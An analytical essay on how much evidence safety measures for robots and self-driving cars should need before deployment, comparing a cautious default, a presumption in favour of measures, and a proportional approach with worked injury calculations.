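Even a speed cap can cause harm. A robot crossing a 12-metre road takes 5.4 seconds at 8 kilometres an hour and 8.6 seconds at 5, which gives traffic more time to hit it. A safety measure caused harm on a far larger scale in Bangladesh, where aid programmes drilled wells to replace surface water that carried cholera. *Hidden Costs of the COVID-19 Pandemic Response* reports that nearly everyone had access to well water by the 1990s and cholera declined, but investigators then found arsenic in the groundwater of 62 of the country's 64 districts. Tesser and Norman list drinking-water supply among the measures that remove a hazard, so the wells would have carried the lighter burden of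 evidence. That presumption is reasonable only if someone still checks such measures for new harms.

The heavier burden can also do harm by delaying measures that work. Tesser and Norman would wait years or decades for evidence on an added measure if necessary. In 2019 they said that vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, did not meet their standard because trials had not yet shown its effect on the cancer itself. National studies in Sweden and England have since found cervical cancer rates nearly 90% lower among women vaccinated young. Girls left unvaccinated until those results arrived would have missed that protection.

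Rose's argument also depends on people being healthy to begin with. Tesser and Norman accept more risk when a patient is already ill and asks for treatment. A robot that injures four people a year is more like an ill patient than a healthy one, so requiring strong evidence that its override does no harm is harder to defend than it would be for a robot that has injured no one.

### A score for safety measures

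Failure-First also proposed a "therapeutic index", which divides the physical harm a measure averts by the physical harm it causes. The harm caused includes more than direct injuries. It also covers the results of false confidence, of warnings that evaluators mistake for refusals, of safety instructions that lose their influence as a robot's records pile up, and of published tests that help attackers. The proposed thresholds are:

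| Index | Treatment on embodied AI |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | Deploy without special monitoring |
| 2 to 5 | Deploy and monitor physical harm |
| 1 to 2 | Deploy only with physical safeguards that compensate |
| Below 1 | Do not deploy |

Suppose an override averts 30 injuries a year across a fleet and causes 20. Its index is 1.5, so the company may use it only with extra physical safeguards. A flashing light that averts 3 injuries a year and causes 0.5 has an index of 6, so the company may use it without restriction. But the override reduces injuries by 10 a year overall, and the light by only 2.5. A company that could afford only one and chose by the index would pick the light, and would have 7.5 more injuries a year than with the override.

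The ratio is useful for measuring how wrong the estimates can be before a measure does more harm than good. The override reaches that point if it causes 60% more injuries than expected, or 32. The light would have to cause more than six times its expected harm. A regulator who distrusts a developer's estimates has good reason to look at the index, but also needs the net number of injuries to see how many more would result from refusing the measure.

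The index also depends on how the company counts harm. Suppose it subtracts 18 of the override's 20 injuries from the benefit instead of counting them as harm caused. It can then report 12 injuries averted and 2 caused, which raises the index from 1.5 to 6 even though the robots hurt just as many people. Failure-First mixes the two methods. Its definition counts harm from a backfire as harm caused, but its example of safety training that backfires in Japanese treats the harm as a negative benefit and arrives at an index below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of harm averted to harm caused.

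The medical name makes the thresholds seem more authoritative than they are. A drug's therapeutic index compares two doses, the one that harms half of the people who take it and the one that helps half of them. A doctor can use it to judge how far the usual dose is from a dangerous one. The index for safety measures compares two effects of the same measure, so it is an ordinary ratio of benefit to harm. Failure-First notes that pharmacologists consider a drug index below 2 narrow, but that is no reason to set a threshold of 2 for robots. Failure-First itself calls its thresholds illustrative.

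Failure-First acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate the index properly, because measuring physical harm in this way is not standard practice. Its rough estimates are far above 1 for force and speed limits and between 0.3 and 1.5 for safety training in robots. The low end of that range would mean a ban and the high end conditional approval, so the estimate can't settle whether to deploy the training. Failure-First also describes a related experiment on a very small language model. It gave no usable score because, at the settings tested, the model either refused almost no harmful requests or produced nonsense.

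### Problems with the checks and their evidence

Failure-First applied its four checks to safety training, output filters and red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), and none passed cleanly. Safety training did worst, failing the check across settings and partly failing the other three. Yet the proposal recommends that developers also check the robot's actions and disclose what their tests left out, not that they withdraw any of these practices. Under its rule, developers should not deploy a measure that fails, so the rule is apparently stricter than its author wants in practice.

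The checks on priorities and institutions are the hardest to pass. Almost any useful measure, including a good emergency stop, makes a company a little less worried about the remaining dangers, and no test of the robot could show otherwise. Taken literally, these checks would block nearly every measure, so the decision rule replaces them with two disclosures, which most developers could write in an afternoon.

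The check on priorities also relies on an estimate that ordinary accidents cause about 60 times as much harm as deliberate attacks. Failure-First has not calibrated this ratio against real deployments. If it is right, a perfect defence against attackers would remove about 1.6% of the total harm, which is still worth having if the defence causes none. The small reduction would matter only if the defence drew money or attention from something better, and the proposal has no measurements of that.

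The finding about robots that warn and then comply has problems too. The main text of the proposal bases the 50% figure on 58 runs, but its list of limitations gives 173. Most of the runs used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger models in commercial robots. It is also unclear whether safety training caused the warnings. Failure-First tested language models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and the larger ones still added cautious wording while complying. Failure-First cites this result in support of its argument, but the result could equally mean that some of the warnings would appear without safety training.

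Evidence that a defence backfires can be wrong. In one set of tests, Failure-First classed a defence as harmful based on simple automated grading, then found no such effect when a language model graded the same answers. Under the Hippocratic rule, that error could have kept a harmless defence off a robot. Failure-First also acknowledges that it has not searched for evidence against its thesis.

The proposal comes from Failure-First, whose only human member is Adrian Wedd. The other team members on its website are AI agents with assigned roles, including commercial lead. Failure-First sells red-team assessments, safety audits and advice, so it could profit if regulators made such assessments compulsory. Robot makers also have money at stake. None of this refutes the argument, but it makes independent replication more important.

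Besides any harm during the wait, compulsory checks might lead some companies to add fewer safety measures. Failure-First replies that when drug companies had to report side effects, medicines improved and innovation did not suffer. But a drug company can't sell a drug without approval, whereas a robot maker that finds the checks on an optional guardrail too expensive can drop the guardrail and still sell the robot. The reply works better for measures that the law already requires.

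*Burden of Proof in Bioethics* criticises the habit of presuming in favour of one policy and making its opponents prove their case. It concludes that decision-makers should choose the policy with the best reasons behind it. Some default is unavoidable while data are scarce, but a default against deploying a safety measure needs its own justification. The developer has the data, which is a reason to make it investigate, but that alone does not justify leaving the robot unprotected.

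The principle also applies to itself, because Failure-First counts regulatory requirements among the safety measures that need evidence before deployment, and a law requiring its own checks would be one. Nobody has tried the checks on a real deployment, and Failure-First acknowledges that they may block good measures. It justifies going ahead anyway by appealing to the precautionary principle, arguing that credible evidence of harm is enough to act on when the cost of assessment is modest. An engineer with a cheap, promising guardrail and a robot that is already injuring people could make the same argument for installing the guardrail now.

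## The view that safety measures should go ahead unless shown to be harmful

An engineer who wants to install a guardrail immediately can defend the decision with an argument about delay. It has four premises:

- The robots are already working among people and will keep working while somebody studies the guardrail.
- Most safety measures reduce harm.
- Showing that a particular measure does so takes months or years.
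- In the meantime, the robots injure people whom the guardrail would have protected.

If all four are true, holding back every safety measure until its developer shows that it is harmless will probably injure more people than it protects. The burden of evidence should therefore fall on objectors, who can still get a measure removed later by showing that it is harmful.

Suppose developers propose ten safety measures for a fleet of robots. Nine would each prevent 10 injuries a year, and one would cause 20. Testing all ten for two years before installing any would identify the harmful one with certainty, but 180 preventable injuries would happen in the meantime. If the developers installed all ten immediately, the harmful one would cause 20 injuries a year until they found it, so waiting would be better only if finding it took more than nine years. If five of the ten were harmful, waiting would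 be better if finding them took more than one year.

The argument therefore depends heavily on most measures being helpful. That is a reasonable guess, because engineers usually design a measure against a known hazard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this guess in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They found that one guardrail cut the share of attacks ending in simulated harm from about 48% to 20%, though guardrails also blocked some safe tasks.

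### Delay as an ethical failure

Public health has an older version of this argument. *The Precautionary Principle, epidemiology and the ethics of delay* (2004) argues that people should prevent or remove a hazard even when they are unsure whether it is present. Its examples of hazards that people recognised or acted on too late include smoking, asbestos and higher travel speeds. It calls these delays ethical failures as well as scientific ones, because they exposed people to preventable harm.

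It blames the delays partly on the misuse of statistical significance tests. Suppose a warehouse had eight robot injuries last year, fitted a new stop, and had four this year. A drop that small could easily be chance, so a significance test would not show that the stop works. But concluding that the stop doesn't work would be a mistake, and removing it for that reason would be a worse one.

The paper is about hazards and does not discuss protective devices or robots. Like Rose's distinction, its rule supports slowing down a dangerous robot more clearly than it supports adding an automatic override. Anyone who doubted the override could cite the same rule to argue for removing it.

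### Why doing nothing is cheap

Requiring companies to prove that a safety measure is harmless also affects what they choose to build. Suppose a guardrail costs $50,000 to develop and would save a robot maker $100,000 a year in compensation to injured workers. The robots last three years, so the guardrail would save $300,000 in total. If the company must first spend $400,000 on trials to show that the guardrail does no harm, the total cost rises to $450,000 and the company drops it. The company can keep selling the robot because nobody has asked for evidence that the robot is safe without the guardrail.

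Companies may have little incentive to add safety measures even before anyone makes them more expensive. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* reports that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build general-purpose AI models for robots, while dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The institute is a new charity seeking donations for this research, so it benefits if readers believe the gap is large. It also concedes that robot makers will have to fix frequent failures, because customers won't accept a robot that keeps breaking things. Companies therefore probably have the least incentive to prevent harms that are too rare to put off customers.

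A more specific example is a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the company's former head of product safety alleges it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Mike Kalil's blog post about the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds the allegation that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". Both allegations come from one side of a dispute over a firing.

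If the claims are true, they support only the part of the incentive argument about companies skipping protection when it is inconvenient. They don't suggest that a burden of evidence was the obstacle, since the alleged reasons were speed and appearance. Letting companies add protection without proof makes it easier to add, but only a legal requirement would make them add it, and a company that dislikes the requirement can then ask for more evidence that it is necessary.

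### Demanding evidence in order to stall

Casper and colleagues use the name "Deny and Delay Playbook" for a tactic that companies used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased research that cast doubt on the risks, then argued that there was too little evidence to act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related problem called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. A robot maker could do this by answering a proposed rule on emergency stops with thousands of pages of test logs.

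Asking a robot maker what evidence would be enough can expose stalling, because a maker that can't name any result that would persuade it is probably not waiting for evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that people who are serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers for action. For example, a maker might agree to fit a stop across its fleet if a six-month trial on 50 robots shows fewer injuries.

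Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue the opposite for process rules, because these usually cost little and produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include incident reports, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers.

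Casper and colleagues answer two objections to these proposals. The first is that the paperwork would be too burdensome. They reply that major AI developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. That is less reassuring for a robot company with 20 employees. The second objection is that information gathered under process rules could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should affect policy.

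Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start from the opposite presumption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, not to Casper and colleagues. They argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, particularly where a less restrictive alternative exists. They also want stronger justification for restrictions that bypass normal lawmaking or that fall on people not directly responsible for the harm. They are mainly concerned about governments blocking the release of AI models that criminals might misuse, and would rather strengthen society's defences.

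The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas where the two camps agree, and these overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. Both works discuss government policy on AI in general, not whether to fit a guardrail to a robot.

The distinction between process and substance weakens the case for installing untested safety measures on robots. Requiring a record of every time an override takes control is process regulation, and the record can't injure anyone. Requiring the override itself is closer to substantive regulation because it changes what the robot may do. By the reasoning of Casper and colleagues, thin evidence could be a fair reason to postpone that requirement. Their reasoning would also support part of what Failure-First proposes, since making developers assess a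 safety measure and publish the results is process regulation too. It gives much less support to Failure-First's default of keeping the measure off the robot if it fails the assessment.

### The argument that robots need guardrails

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that rely on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They argue that training such a model to behave safely is not enough, because when the training fails, no separate safeguard stops a bad decision from reaching the motors.

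A single added check isn't enough either. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous. A language model might detect that danger but is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a guardrail made of separate parts. Monitors check what the robot perceives, plans and does for signs of danger. One gate uses their warnings to reject unsafe plans before the robot carries them out, and another corrects individual movements as they happen. The robot's own model cannot bypass either gate, and engineers can test or replace each part separately.

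This supports the delay argument in two ways. First, if a robot needs a guardrail, leaving it without one for two years is dangerous. Second, Kim and colleagues consider exhaustive testing before deployment infeasible in open-ended settings such as homes, because the possible combinations of tasks and circumstances are practically unlimited. A developer who had to prove a guardrail harmless in every home would therefore never finish testing.

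But if nobody can test a robot in every situation, nobody can test whether its guardrail helps in every situation either. Kim and colleagues also argue for a type of design, using worked examples rather than trials. A robot that needs a guardrail may still be more dangerous with a badly designed one than with none. Kim and colleagues take no position on who should carry the burden of evidence.

One of their examples shows how a guardrail could backfire. A household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A guardrail with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, so the robot freezes while holding the pan. In their better design, the guardrail requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre from the child instead of 0.3 metres. The robot slows down, goes around and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

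Kim and colleagues also note that several strict checks can combine to stop the robot doing anything useful, and that a guardrail built on a model similar to the robot's own may make the same mistakes. A presumption in favour of safety measures would allow a guardrail that freezes the robot as readily as one that steers it around a child, at least until the freezing hurt someone.

### What the robots do during the wait

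The delay argument assumes that the robots keep working without protection. Whether they do makes a large difference, which a hypothetical warehouse can illustrate. Its robots carry boxes, and a developer offers an override that brakes or swerves when it predicts a collision. Testing the override will take six months. The expected injuries over that period are:

| What happens during the six months | Injuries |
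|---|---|
| Robots run without the override | 6 |
| Robots run with the override, and it works | 2 |
| Robots run with the override, and it backfires | 9 |
| Robots stand idle and people carry the boxes | 5 |

Suppose first that the robots are already in use and will stay in use. Waiting for the tests means four more injuries if the override works and three fewer if it backfires. Fitting the override immediately therefore reduces expected injuries during the six months as long as the chance of a backfire is below four in seven, or about 57%. Almost any sensible engineering argument would meet that standard, so the delay argument is strong in this case.

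Now suppose the robots are new, and the warehouse may not start them until the tests are finished. No unprotected robot can hit anyone during the wait, because none are running. But the warehouse goes without the robots' benefits, which include their speed, savings on wages and any injuries they would have spared the people carrying boxes. Those people will suffer five injuries during the wait, compared with two if the warehouse used robots with a working override. Starting the robots with the untested override reduces expected injuries only if the chance of a backfire is below three in seven, or about 43%.

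That result holds only if carrying boxes is dangerous. If the boxes are light and people would suffer only one injury in six months, the robots are more dangerous than having no robots, even with a perfect override. Waiting then prevents injuries, though it leads to late orders and overtime. The company may reasonably care about those problems, but it can't claim that the delay is hurting people.

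The company also partly decides whether the robots keep running. In the first case, it could switch off its unprotected robots and have five injuries instead of six. A company that refuses to do so, then cites the injuries as a reason to skip the tests, is relying on a danger it has chosen to continue. This criticism applies less to a hospital whose patients would go without meals if the robots stopped.

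Operators often have options between running as usual and stopping. The warehouse could run its robots at half speed during the tests, or only in aisles closed to people. If either measure cut injuries to three in six months, running at full speed with the untested override would be safer only if the override's chance of backfiring were below one in seven. Skipping the tests therefore takes more evidence when the temporary protection is better.

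### What counts as a safety measure

A presumption in favour of safety measures also gives companies a reason to call things safety measures. Suppose a company releases an update that adds a sensor to detect people earlier and also raises the robots' top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres a second. The company calls this a safety update, and the sensor might prevent some collisions. But a robot at the new speed has about 78% more kinetic energy, so the remaining collisions will be worse. If the burden of evidence depends on the label, workers have to prove that the update is harmful.

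If safety measures go ahead unless shown to be harmful, a company may prefer to describe a convenience feature as a safety measure. The EU's AI Act gives companies the opposite incentive. It places heavier duties on safety components, so a company may prefer to describe a protective feature as a convenience.

A narrower presumption would avoid some of this. It could cover only measures that mainly restrict what the robot already does, such as a lower speed limit, and developers would have to separate out any change that makes the robot faster or stronger. The warehouse could then install the new sensor immediately and keep the old speed until there was evidence about the higher one. The presumption would still cover some bad measures, such as the guardrail that freezes a robot holding a hot pan, because they are also restrictions.

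### What an objector would need to show

The presumption protects people only if somebody can discover that a measure is harmful. Suppose a union representative at the warehouse knows of three workers hurt by boxes that fell when the override made a robot brake hard. These injuries are good evidence that the override can hurt people, but weak evidence that it has done more harm than good, because the representative doesn't know how many collisions it prevented.

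To show that the override backfired, the representative would need the number of injuries and hours of operation before and after the company installed it, preferably with the same figures for similar robots that never had it. Records of each intervention would also help, including what the sensors detected and whether anyone was in danger. The representative would need to know which version of the override was running during the accidents, because a software update may have changed it since.

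The company has nearly all of this information. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), many proposals put the burden of proof on AI providers because providers know more than regulators do. An injured worker usually knows even less than a regulator.

Going to court may not help much. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined disputes over AI and other automated systems. They found that people who challenge a system must explain why they need access to its inner workings, but often can't do so convincingly without that access. They call this problem the privatization of proof. Their cases involve areas such as criminal evidence, immigration and insurance rather than robots, but an injured warehouse worker could easily face the same problem.

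Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access. One of those courts, in California, relied on expert testimony and published studies that came largely from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it. A New Jersey court later allowed access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven published studies presented to it.

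The defence in the New Jersey case was unusually lucky that a court had earlier ordered the release of the code of FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit found that FST left out some weak genetic evidence, which could make a defendant seem more likely to be guilty. The program's documentation had not disclosed this. A robot's override could contain a similar undisclosed choice, such as ignoring objects below a certain height, and a worker who read only the manual would not know about it.

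People inside the company may know about such a problem, but speaking up is risky. The former safety head at Figure AI alleges that the company fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law. Some problems are never written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help somebody sue them. If developers don't have to keep records, an objector who wins access to a company's files may find few records there.

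A workable presumption would therefore split the burden, as a British murder trial does with self-defence. The three injuries from falling boxes might be enough to require the company to release its records and show that the override still prevents more harm than it causes. The worker wouldn't necessarily need the source code. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so records of use and the chance to run tests may reveal as much as the code. If the company had kept the override's log, the union could probably answer most of its questions by reading it and spending a day testing one of the robots.

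## The view that the required evidence should depend on the measure

On the third view, the evidence required for a safety measure should rise with the damage the measure could do before anyone stops it, so no single presumption suits both a flashing light and software that can take over the steering. The two previous views each apply one presumption to every measure, either for or against it.

### Why precaution cannot pick a presumption

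Cass Sunstein's criticism that the precautionary principle is incoherent applies to its strong form, which requires regulation, however expensive, for even a speculative danger to people or nature. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that this rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because regulation creates possible risks too. Regulation can deprive people of benefits. Slow approval of new drugs, for example, protects patients from badly tested medicines but keeps good ones from others. Regulation can also lead to harmful substitutes. When the American environmental regulator tried to ban asbestos, many of the likely replacements were also known to cause cancer.

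The delivery robot from earlier sections has the same problem. Without a guardrail it may hit a pedestrian, and with one it may freeze in front of a bus. If the city bans the robot, vans will make the deliveries, and vans also hit people. All three options carry a credible risk of serious injury, so the strong principle rules out all three. Sunstein (2010) writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that it "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

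Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and miss others. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. An injury caused by a new guardrail feels like a loss, while one it would have prevented feels normal. People also judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so someone who has just read about a robot hitting a child will probably want the guardrail immediately. The principle can therefore support either presumption, depending on which accident was in the news.

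Sunstein's argument doesn't refute the two presumptions. A presumption only settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and Failure-First's version doesn't cause paralysis, because it allows a measure whose benefits exceed its harm by a margin. Sunstein also accepts weak versions of the principle, including the Rio wording. Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that even the strong version need not demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs, and that shifting the burden makes firms study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. But Sunstein's argument does show that "better safe than sorry" is no reason to prefer one presumption to the other, because each leaves somebody exposed to harm.

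### Weighing one risk against another

Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* collects cases in which an effort to reduce one danger created another. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) develops the analysis by comparing regulation with medical treatment and its side effects. The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure creates or increases.

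Wiener's examples include American airbags. By the government's count in 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved for each death on the driver's side and about five on the passenger's. On Failure-First's therapeutic index, both would have scored above 5, the level at which a measure needs no special monitoring.

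A "do no harm" rule would have ruled out both airbags, including the one that saved 1,500 people. Ignoring side effects in the hope that another agency will deal with them would have left the children unprotected. Wiener also finds the rule "more good than harm" too weak, because it doesn't help choose among several measures that all pass. The aim should be the largest difference between the harm a measure removes and the harm it adds.

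Engineers can pursue that aim by trading one risk for the other, as with a less powerful airbag that kills fewer children but saves fewer adults. Or they can look for a design that reduces both risks, such as an airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat. Ding and colleagues tried to do the second when they chose a balanced halt for their humanoid, which, if it works, stops the robot's arms without making the robot fall.

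Studying side effects takes time, though, and the target risk continues in the meantime. Wiener therefore wants to minimise the combined burden of analysis and mistakes, which means analysing more when the stakes are high and less when the decision is urgent. But nobody knows how much a side effect matters until they have studied it a little, and deciding how much to study it also takes some study. Wiener finds no exact solution and suggests that agencies try working in stages. For a robot, that might mean spending an afternoon on a rough estimate, then doing a longer study only if the estimate is alarming or leaves the decision unclear.

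### A precaution that passes its own test

The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's criticism. Some defenders had proposed ignoring any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed level. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel points out that the contradiction returns when the evidence for the precaution's own dangers rises above that level.

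Steel's answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly. Each version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, an amount of evidence and a response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that to choose a version, decision-makers first set a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the lowest requirement for evidence that still gives consistent advice.

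Suppose a city wants delivery robots to seriously injure nobody. It first tries the rule "act against anything that could possibly cause a serious injury". The robot could cause one, so the rule requires a guardrail, but the guardrail could cause one too, so the rule also forbids it. The city then raises the standard of evidence to a recorded injury or a realistic test. A robot broke someone's hip last year, and there is no such evidence against the guardrail, so the rule now recommends the guardrail without contradiction. If a later test shows that the guardrail makes the robot freeze in traffic, the rule excludes the guardrail and the city has to consider another measure, such as a lower speed limit.

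Steel adds that uncertainty must not be a reason to do nothing, and that comparing the costs of different precautions must not be an excuse to keep delaying.

The weak point is that a new measure may have a clean record only because nobody has tested it. If the city applied consistency mechanically, it would favour whichever guardrail engineers had studied least. It could require a search for problems first, but it would then have to decide how long to search. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the book leaves terms such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague, although much depends on them.

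Steel and the reviewer also disagree about the kind of analysis that Graham and Wiener do. Steel considers it biased against regulation because its practitioners look for unwelcome side effects and overlook welcome ones. The reviewer blames the practitioners for this rather than the method. Either way, a fair assessment of a guardrail should include unplanned benefits, such as when an engineer finds a faulty camera by checking a log of blocked movements.

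### When to deploy and when to test

Proportionality helps to decide which precautions are acceptable, but not whether to test one before using it. A simple calculation can help with that. It needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the measure backfires.
- g is the number of injuries it prevents each month if it works.
- l is the number of injuries it adds each month if it backfires.
- t is the number of months that testing takes.
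- d is the number of months until somebody notices a backfire and reverses it.

If the measure works, deploying it at once prevents g injuries a month during the t months that testing would have taken. The chance of this is 1 − p, so the expected gain is (1 − p)gt. If the measure backfires, deploying it at once adds l injuries a month for d months, so the expected loss is pld. After that, both choices lead to the same place, with a good measure in use or a bad one gone. Deploying at once therefore beats testing first when:

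(1 − p)gt > pld

This is the earlier comparison of B and H with time included, where B is gt and H is ld.

Suppose a company is considering a safety measure that has a 10% chance of backfiring. The measure would prevent 10 injuries a month if it works and add 20 a month if it backfires. Testing would take 12 months, and staff would notice a backfire within 3. Deploying at once would prevent an expected 0.9 × 10 × 12 = 108 injuries and add an expected 0.1 × 20 × 3 = 6, so the company should deploy it without waiting for the test. This would hold even if an estimate were badly wrong. With the other estimates unchanged, the chance of a backfire would have to exceed two in three, or a backfire would have to go unnoticed for more than 54 months, before waiting became the better choice.

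Another measure might have a 20% chance of backfiring. If it worked, it would prevent 10 injuries a month, and testing it would again take 12 months. A backfire would add 100 injuries a month for 60 months. The expected gain from skipping the test is 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96 injuries prevented, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 × 60 = 1,200 injuries added. The company should test first unless it can show that the chance of a backfire is below about 2%.

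The second measure is only twice as likely to backfire as the first. Most of the difference between them comes from the harm a backfire would do before it ended, which is 60 injuries for the first and 6,000 for the second. An argument based on how often safety measures backfire in general can therefore leave out the most important fact about a particular measure.

A company could also deploy a measure while testing it, so that a backfire would last no longer than the tests. For the second measure, that reduces the expected loss from 1,200 to 240, which is still more than 96. Deploying it at once would make sense only if somebody could detect and reverse a backfire in less than 4.8 months.

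### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes a perfect test. A real test will pass some harmful measures and fail some good ones, and both errors reduce the benefit of waiting. If the test missed half of all backfires, waiting would avoid only 600 of the 1,200 expected injuries in the second case. Waiting would still be justified, but it might not be with a weaker test.

It also assumes that the company can reverse the measure. If nobody can remove it, d becomes the machine's remaining life. For a robot with ten years of service left, the expected loss in the first case rises from 6 to 240, so the company should test the measure before adding it.

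The third assumption is that the machine runs during the tests. If it stands idle instead, skipping the tests has less benefit and may have none, as in the warehouse example.

The formula also treats all injuries alike, so a user would have to give more weight to a death than to a bruise. Someone also has to estimate the numbers, and a company in a hurry will tend to guess a low p, while a cautious regulator may guess a high one. Wiener describes a common double standard in which officials accept flimsy evidence of the target risk but ignore countervailing risks or demand hard proof of them. Estimating g and l with the same degree of caution would avoid that, though it wouldn't make either number accurate.

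### What should raise the burden

Assessors often won't know p for a new measure, but they can learn a good deal about l and d from its design. This is probably the best practical argument for this view.

On this view, a safety measure needs more evidence if it can override the machine. Unlike a warning light, which can't move a robot, software that can brake, swerve or cut the power controls the machine's full weight and speed, and may intervene at the wrong moment.

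The value of d is higher when effects are hard to see. Wiener quotes a finding that hospitals detected only about 5% of the injuries their medicines caused, even though trained staff were watching the patients. A robot company that relies on customer complaints may do no better, particularly if the injuries look like ordinary accidents.

Effects that are hard to undo also raise d. Engineers can reverse a software update in minutes if they have kept the old version. But if a warehouse took down a fence because its robots had a new guardrail, the fence will still be gone after engineers remove the guardrail.

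Releasing a measure to a whole fleet at once is more complicated. Ten times as many robots means about ten times as many injuries prevented or added, so g and l rise together and the result of the inequality doesn't change. A backfire may even become apparent sooner in a large fleet, because injuries accumulate faster. But no unaltered robots remain for comparison, and all the robots can fail together, for example by freezing across a city when it starts to snow.

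A city might also reasonably want protection from a rare disaster even if taking the chance would be better on average. Sunstein observes that most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason. Releasing an update to a few robots at a time is a form of insurance, in which the other robots go without the update's protection for a while in exchange for a lower risk of a rare disaster.

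A developer can reduce its burden of evidence by changing the design. An off switch, a record of every intervention and a staged release all reduce d, and a limit on how hard the software can brake may reduce l. A fixed presumption gives developers less reason to make these improvements, because the requirement stays the same either way.

### Four measures compared

The inequality gives different results for delivery robots with a speed cap, a warning light or a guardrail, and for self-driving cars with an automatic pull-over. The numbers here are invented, with g and l in injuries per month across a fleet and t and d in months.

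| Measure | p | g | t | l | d | Expected gain from deploying at once | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | 0.05 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 22.8 | 0.1 |
| Warning light | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 24 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Guardrail that can freeze the robot | 0.25 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Automatic pull-over | 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 36 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

A short written analysis should be enough for the speed cap. Its main danger is that robots take longer to cross roads, and staff can raise the limit again as soon as they see a problem.

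The warning light could also cause injuries, because pedestrians might learn to assume that a robot with no flashing light is safe. It could take years for anyone to trace an injury to that habit. But the expected gain and loss are both under three injuries, so a large trial would hardly be worthwhile. The burden of evidence should be low because little is at stake, even though nobody can be sure that the light helps.

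Whether the company should test the guardrail first depends on monitoring. With the numbers in the table, it should, because the expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain of 22.5. If the robots report every freeze and an engineer reads the reports each week, the company might notice a backfire in 3 months instead of 12, which would cut the expected loss to 7.5. A regulator could reasonably allow the guardrail only with those reports.

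The pull-over should carry the heaviest burden of the four because it takes control of a car in traffic. It happens only after a fault, so evidence from the road accumulates slowly. If a large fleet pulls over 40 times a month and one manoeuvre in 20 injures somebody who would otherwise have been unhurt, that adds two injuries a month, which may be spread over several cities and look like ordinary crashes. Meeting the heavier burden need not take long, because engineers can cause the fault deliberately on a test track and repeat the manoeuvre 40 times in a few days. If using a track cuts testing from 12 months to 2, the gain from skipping the tests falls from 9.6 injuries avoided to 1.6.

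### Provisional deployment

A company can deploy a measure provisionally instead of withholding it or releasing it everywhere. It fits the measure to some of its machines for a limited time and agrees in advance on the conditions for withdrawing it.

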